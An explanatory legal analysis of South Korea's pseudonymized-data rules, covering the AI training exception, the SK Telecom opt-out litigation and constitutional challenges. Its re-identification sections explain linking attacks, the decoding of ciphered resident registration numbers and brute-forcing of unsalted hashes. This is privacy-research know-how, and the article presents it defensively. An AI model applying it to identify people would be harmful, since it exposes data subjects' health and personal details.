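Article 37, the right to suspend processing, is missing from Shin & Kim's list. On paper, then, people keep this right when a company uses their original data but lose it once the company pseudonymizes the data. Those who keep the right may struggle to use it, since the company doesn't have to notify them and they would need to find the project in a privacy policy or on the PIPC's website.

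Civic groups were still trying to stop the bill a week before the vote. They objected to training AI systems on raw, identifiable data without consent, according to Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage*. The PIPC defended the bill in its press release on the vote, arguing that sandboxes under industry-promotion laws had not protected privacy well enough and that permission should come from the general data protection law, with its own review and supervision. That is a fair criticism of the sandboxes, but it doesn't answer people who think companies should ask for consent first.

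The law moves the decision from accountable controllers to the regulator, the PIPC, and Min asks in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, "Who supervises the supervisor?" The question has some force because the PIPC proposed the exception it will now administer, and one of its officials said in December 2025 that supplying pseudonymized training data would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Publishing each approval will help outsiders judge whether the PIPC is being too generous, if the summaries are detailed enough.

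The PIPC published a draft enforcement decree on 23 November 2026. It would require companies to put someone in charge of the data and to destroy the data once they no longer need them, 박 reported. Developers of high-risk technology would have to assess the risks beforehand and strictly control access and use, 박 wrote the next day. Destroying the data helps protect against leaks, but a trained model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data afterwards. The public can comment until 4 January 2027, according to Newspim's report on the decree (2026). The exception takes effect about two months later, on 9 March.

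## Re-identification risk and the right to refuse

Pseudonymizing a record removes the name but leaves other facts about the person, some of which other people usually know. An employer knows when an employee was on sick leave, for example, and a neighbor knows roughly how old someone is. Anyone who knows enough of these facts can search pseudonymized data for the matching record. This is called linking, and it doesn't require the additional information that controllers must keep secure by law.

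### How linking works

Suppose that the hospital in the earlier example gives pseudonymized records to a company but leaves in each patient's district. Four of the invented rows look like this:

| Code | Sex | Born | District | Admitted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7F3A91 | F | 1983 | Mapo-gu | March 2025 | Type 2 diabetes |
| C20B44 | F | 1983 | Mapo-gu | June 2025 | Appendicitis |
| 91D7E0 | F | 1979 | Mapo-gu | March 2025 | Asthma |
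| 5A68FC | M | 1983 | Mapo-gu | March 2025 | Depression |

An analyst at the company used to work with Kim Min-ji and knows that she was born in 1983, lives in Mapo-gu and spent part of March 2025 in hospital. Only the first row fits, so the analyst learns that she has diabetes, along with anything else in that row, even though the table that matches codes to patients never left the hospital.

The district does a lot of the work here. If the hospital admits 50,000 people from Seoul in a year, spread evenly over two sexes, 80 birth years and 12 months, the number who share Kim's sex, birth year and month of admission is

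50,000 / (2 × 80 × 12) ≈ 26.

Dividing by Seoul's 25 districts leaves about one matching row. If the hospital deletes the district, the analyst has roughly a 1 in 26 chance of picking the right row. That protects Kim fairly well unless most of the 26 patients have the same diagnosis, in which case the analyst can probably infer hers without knowing which row is hers.

A match can also be wrong. If the company received only a tenth of the records, the one row that fits may belong to another woman, in which case the analyst will believe something false about Kim. Every column that makes the data more useful for training a model is also another fact somebody could match on. A phone company's location history for a single subscriber contains hundreds of such facts.

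### The prescription data study

*De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data* (Sweeney and Yoo, 2015), the best-known Korean experiment, exposed a cruder failure than linking. It examined records of dead patients that contained no names or addresses but did include 23,163 resident registration numbers, with letters in place of the digits. The format appeared to match data that IMS Health, a US company, was collecting on millions of living South Koreans. About 1,200 doctors and 900 other people had sued IMS Health over this in 2013, and the company argued in part that nobody could decrypt the numbers by reasonable means.

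A resident registration number has 13 digits. The first six give the date of birth, the seventh shows sex and century of birth, and the next four show where the person was born. The twelfth separates people who would otherwise share a number. The last is a check digit, calculated from the other twelve to catch typing errors.

Sweeney and Yoo broke the code twice. The first time, they used only logic and a spreadsheet. The third character stood for the first digit of the month, which must be 0 or 1, and only the letters *a* and *j* appeared there. Nine digits can follow a 0 (January to September), but only three can follow a 1. In the file, nine different letters followed *j* and three followed *a*, so *j* was 0 and *a* was 1. They decoded the days, sexes and sequence numbers the same way, then worked out the last few letters from the check-digit formula.

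For the second attempt, the researchers ignored dates and used a computer to search for substitutions that made every check digit correct. Ten substitutions remained after 16 rounds. Only one of them used all the digits, and it was the one the researchers had already found by hand. The check digits were correct for 23,161 of the 23,163 numbers. Of the other two, one was a foreigner's registration number and one looked like an error.

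Sweeney and Yoo did not match the registration numbers to names. That step might have been easy for living patients, because a 2011 breach at the web company SK Communications had leaked the names and registration numbers of 35 million people.

The study is five years older than the pseudonymized data rule, so it can't show how often someone could re-identify data prepared under the PIPC's guidelines. A competent reviewer today would reject a cipher this weak. But the study does undermine one of the rule's assumptions, that data are safe while the additional information is stored somewhere else. Sweeney and Yoo worked out the key from the data itself, so storing it separately would not have stopped them.

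Hashing only partly protects South Korean resident registration numbers. Sweeney and Yoo recommend it over reversible encryption, but they also describe how Sweeney had earlier hashed every possible US Social Security number in seconds and looked up the originals in the resulting table. The Korean number is longer but has a similar weakness. A century has about 36,500 birth dates. With two sexes, 10,000 place codes and ten sequence digits, there are at most 7.3 billion candidates, because the check digit is calculated from the other digits. A computer that hashes 100 million candidates a second can hash them all in 73 seconds. A controller can prevent this attack by mixing a secret key into the hash, or by using random codes instead.

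The Scatter Lab decision concerns data published partly under the rule, but the PIPC found only that the chat sentences could identify people, not that anyone had been identified. The number of known cases is a poor measure of the risk because an analyst who recognizes a former colleague has good reason to keep quiet, and Article 28-7 exempts controllers from telling data subjects about leaks of pseudonymized data.

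### The dispute over Article 28-7

Civil society groups argue that pseudonymized data can be traced back to people who never agreed to its new use, and that Article 28-7 removes the rights that would let them find out about that use or object to it. When the groups went to court, they said that once a company has the data, data subjects cannot control or monitor what the company does with it, according to Kim Daehyun's *Court Rules "SKT to Stop Pseudonymizing Personal Data," Subscribers Win Lawsuit*.

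The first step is stronger for some data than for others. CT scans from which faces can be recovered are far riskier than a table of ages and blood sugar levels. The second is true, because the rule is meant to allow processing without consent. The third is true of the pseudonymized copy, though people keep their rights over the original. The groups therefore have most of their facts right, and the remaining question is whether there is a good enough reason to take the rights away.

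One argument from defenders of the article is that Article 28-5 already prohibits re-identification, with a possible prison sentence. That should deter a company with a reputation to protect and a legal department, but it will do much less to deter a thief or a curious analyst who expects never to be caught.

The other reason, which the Constitutional Court has accepted, is practical. To show a patient her record, a hospital must know which record is hers, and pseudonymization is supposed to make that impossible. Kim Hyun-kyung (2024), in *「개인정보 보호법」상 "가명처리"와 "개인정보 처리정지권" 해석의 합리화 방안 검토*, quotes the court's explanation that controllers would have to be free to reverse the pseudonymization whenever somebody asked, and would have to give each new recipient the additional information with the data. The data would then be hardly safer than ordinary personal data.

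The need to re-identify people is a good reason to deny them a right to see or correct a pseudonymized record, but a weak reason for some of the other exemptions. If a data set leaked, a hospital could notify everyone whose records went into it without working out which row belonged to whom. And if a patient says in advance that she doesn't want her record used, the hospital can remove it while her name is still attached.

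Open Net wants exemptions from data subjects' rights to depend on the research. Article 89 of the GDPR lets EU and national law restrict certain rights for research and statistics, but only where those rights are likely to "render impossible or seriously impair" the work and the restriction is necessary. South Korea removes the rights for pseudonymized data whether or not they would hinder the work. In *PIPA's misguided derogation on pseudonymized data puts privacy at risk* (2020), Open Net warned that a phone company could pseudonymize its entire customer database, leave the keys with a third party and then refuse every customer request.

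The phone company example relied on the 2020 wording, which covered all pseudonymized data regardless of purpose. Article 28-7 now applies to data processed under the pseudonymized data rule, so a company could not use it to exempt ordinary customer files. The broader criticism still holds, because a project that could easily accommodate a few hundred refusals gets the same exemption as a project that those refusals would ruin.

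Refusals can harm research, particularly when the people who refuse differ from those who don't. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 patients have a stigmatized disease. If 20% of them refuse and only 1% of the others do, the disease appears in 0.81% of the remaining records instead of 1%, and researchers will underestimate it by about a fifth. A test like the GDPR's could exempt that study from the right to refuse but deny an exemption to a company training a model to predict which customers will cancel.

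### The SK Telecom case

In October 2020, two months after the rule took effect, several groups tested whether people could refuse in advance. They included People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the lawyers' association Minbyun, Seoul YMCA and the Progressive Network Center. The groups asked SK Telecom, a mobile phone operator, whether it had pseudonymized customers' data and whether those customers could see all of it, and demanded that the company stop pseudonymizing it.

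The case centered on one subscriber's request. On 19 October the subscriber emailed the company to demand that it not pseudonymize their data in future for its own or others' research, statistics or archiving. The company refused on 30 October. According to Kim Daehyun, it argued that the rights to access data and suspend processing are limited for data that have already been pseudonymized. That didn't really answer a request about future pseudonymization. Five subscribers sued on 8 February 2021.

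They won in the Seoul Central District Court on 19 January 2023. The court treated pseudonymizing identifiable data and processing the resulting pseudonymized data as separate acts, and held that Article 28-7 removes only the right to suspend the second. The court reasoned that if the article removed both rights, people would have no way to control pseudonymized data. It ordered SK Telecom not to pseudonymize the five subscribers' data.

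On 20 December 2023, the Seoul High Court agreed but narrowed the order, according to Asia Economy's *Court Orders "SKT Must Stop Using Pseudonymization for Personal Data"*. The new order barred SK Telecom only from pseudonymizing the subscribers' data for use under Article 28-2. The first order had gone further than the subscribers asked and could have stopped the company from pseudonymizing their data for other reasons under other laws.

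The Supreme Court reversed this on 18 July 2025. The published judgment, *2024다210554 처리정지* (2025), omits the company's name, but *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI* (Lee, 2025) identifies the plaintiffs as SK Telecom users. Four justices held unanimously that pseudonymizing data is not "processing" in the sense of Article 37, so a data subject has no right to stop it. They did not rule on the company's other grounds of appeal and sent the case back to the High Court, which must follow their interpretation.

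### Whether pseudonymizing is processing

The Supreme Court began with PIPA's definitions. The list of acts that count as processing does not mention pseudonymization, which legislators defined separately in 2020. The justices took this as a sign that pseudonymization is not processing. They also pointed out that it lowers the risk of identification, whereas the listed acts can endanger people's privacy. Article 3 mentions it alongside anonymization as a way of protecting people. Finally, the legislators had wanted to encourage the use of data for new industries and technologies such as AI.

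The argument from the definitions is weak, because a law can define one kind of processing separately when it needs special rules. PIPA's definition, which the judgment quotes, describes pseudonymization as *processing* data so that nobody can recognize the individual, and it uses the same Korean word, *cheori*, as Article 37. This ordinary word can also mean "treat", so the shared wording doesn't settle the matter, but it gives the court little support.

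Open Net (2025) called the decision "simply illogical", arguing that pseudonymizing data removes identifiers and is therefore partial destruction, which is on the list. The justices' reasoning answers this, because destroying data under PIPA means making further processing impossible, and pseudonymized data exist to be processed further. But editing is also on the list, and the justices did not explain why replacing a name with a code, which looks very much like editing, doesn't count.

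Their point about protection is better, but it mixes up two reasons for pseudonymizing. A phone company may replace names with codes so that a thief gets less from its customer files, or because the law then lets it use the data for research that the customers never agreed to. A customer would have no reason to stop pseudonymization for security, but pseudonymization for research exposes them to a new use of their data and works as what Min calls a gateway. The High Court's order had already separated the two, since it left SK Telecom free to pseudonymize for security.

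Kim Hyun-kyung made a stronger case for the company in 2024, before the Supreme Court ruled. Kim argues that if the law bars people from objecting to the use of pseudonymized data, it must also bar them from objecting to the steps that pseudonymize the data, because the use depends on those steps.

A right to refuse is compatible with Article 28-2, which lets a controller process pseudonymized data without consent. Under the High Court's reading, SK Telecom would not have had to ask any customer for permission. It would have had to leave out the five people who objected, but could still have used everyone else's data.

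A second defense doesn't depend on the meaning of "processing". Article 37 lets a controller refuse to suspend processing if a law makes special provision for it, and Kim Hyun-kyung considers Article 28-2 such a provision. The High Court disagreed because Article 28-2 permits the processing of *pseudonymized* data but does not expressly permit anyone to create them. That reading is very literal, but the PIPC saw enough of a gap to propose an amendment on the subject in January 2021. This defense would have been a safer way for the Supreme Court to rule for SK Telecom, because the court could have upheld the refusal without suggesting that an operation on millions of people's records is not processing.

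The lower courts' reading therefore fits the wording of the law better, but their result is a problem because Article 37 grants an unusually powerful right. Kim Hyun-kyung points out that data subjects need no reason to invoke it beyond a change of mind. A controller that ignores a valid demand and keeps using the data commits a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. A controller that complies must take measures such as destroying the data. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people who object to research on their data must give reasons related to their own situation, and they can't object if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

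South Korean law therefore went from a nearly unconditional veto to no veto. The European rule falls between the two. Kim Hyun-kyung wants legislators to specify the grounds for suspending processing and to separate suspension from destruction. Open Net wants exemptions only where a right would make the research difficult. They disagree about the judgment, but a qualified right to object would partly satisfy both.

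For now, an SK Telecom subscriber who doesn't want their data pseudonymized has few options. They can still use Article 37 to ask the company to suspend processing of the original records, but the company can refuse if it needs that processing to provide the service, unless the subscriber clearly says they want to end the contract. In practice, they may have to change phone companies, and the new company can also pseudonymize their data.

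### The constitutional challenge and the reform bill

Civic groups had meanwhile challenged the rule itself in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it violated the constitutional right to control one's personal information. In 2021 the court's own research institute published a report suggesting that the rule might be unconstitutional, according to *Implications of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Legislation* (Takagi and Hyun, 2024). The court nonetheless dismissed the complaints in October 2023, between the subscribers' two victories over SK Telecom.

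The court accepted that the rule restricts the right but found it proportionate. It reasoned that research on large amounts of data has great public value, while the disadvantage to individuals is limited because the data don't directly identify them and can be used only for certain purposes. *가명정보의 법적 쟁점과 법익 형량에 관한 검토* (2025), an article from Chonnam National University's law institute, criticizes the courts for giving too little weight to the imperfections of pseudonymization and the breadth of the permitted purposes. It proposes that people's control over their data should vary with the purpose, and that they should share in the value the data create.

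The decision also fits badly with the Supreme Court's later one. The Constitutional Court argued that, in practice, nobody can exercise rights over data once a controller has pseudonymized it. That argument did not rule out objecting beforehand, and the High Court recognized a right to do so two months later. The Supreme Court then rejected that right, for reasons unrelated to whether such an objection is practical.

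Taiwan's Constitutional Court reached a different result on a similar question in 2022. In 2012, several people had asked the national health insurance agency not to release their data to third parties for purposes unrelated to insurance, and the agency refused. According to *憲法法庭 111年憲判字第 13號判決部分不同意見書*, by one of the court's justices, 謝 (2022), the court held that the lack of any provision allowing people to stop such secondary use violated their constitutional right to information privacy. The case concerned Taiwan's health insurance and data protection laws, so it offers little guidance on interpreting PIPA, but it shows that a court can take the value of health research seriously and still require a right to opt out.

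Open Net has also tried to change Article 28-7 through the legislature, backing a bill with Min Byoungdug, a Democratic Party legislator. Under the bill, people would lose their rights only where exercising them would make the research difficult. The change had not become law by the end of July 2025, when Open Net called for it again in response to the Supreme Court. The amendments of August 2026 left the pseudonymized data rule in place.

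Min Byoungdug's other bill on personal data was more successful. According to Shin & Kim, it was one of the two bills behind the AI exception. Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Progressive Network Center, which had all taken part in the SK Telecom campaign, opposed both bills in a joint statement in April 2025, partly because, in their view, the bills gave no rights or remedies to the people whose data companies would use.
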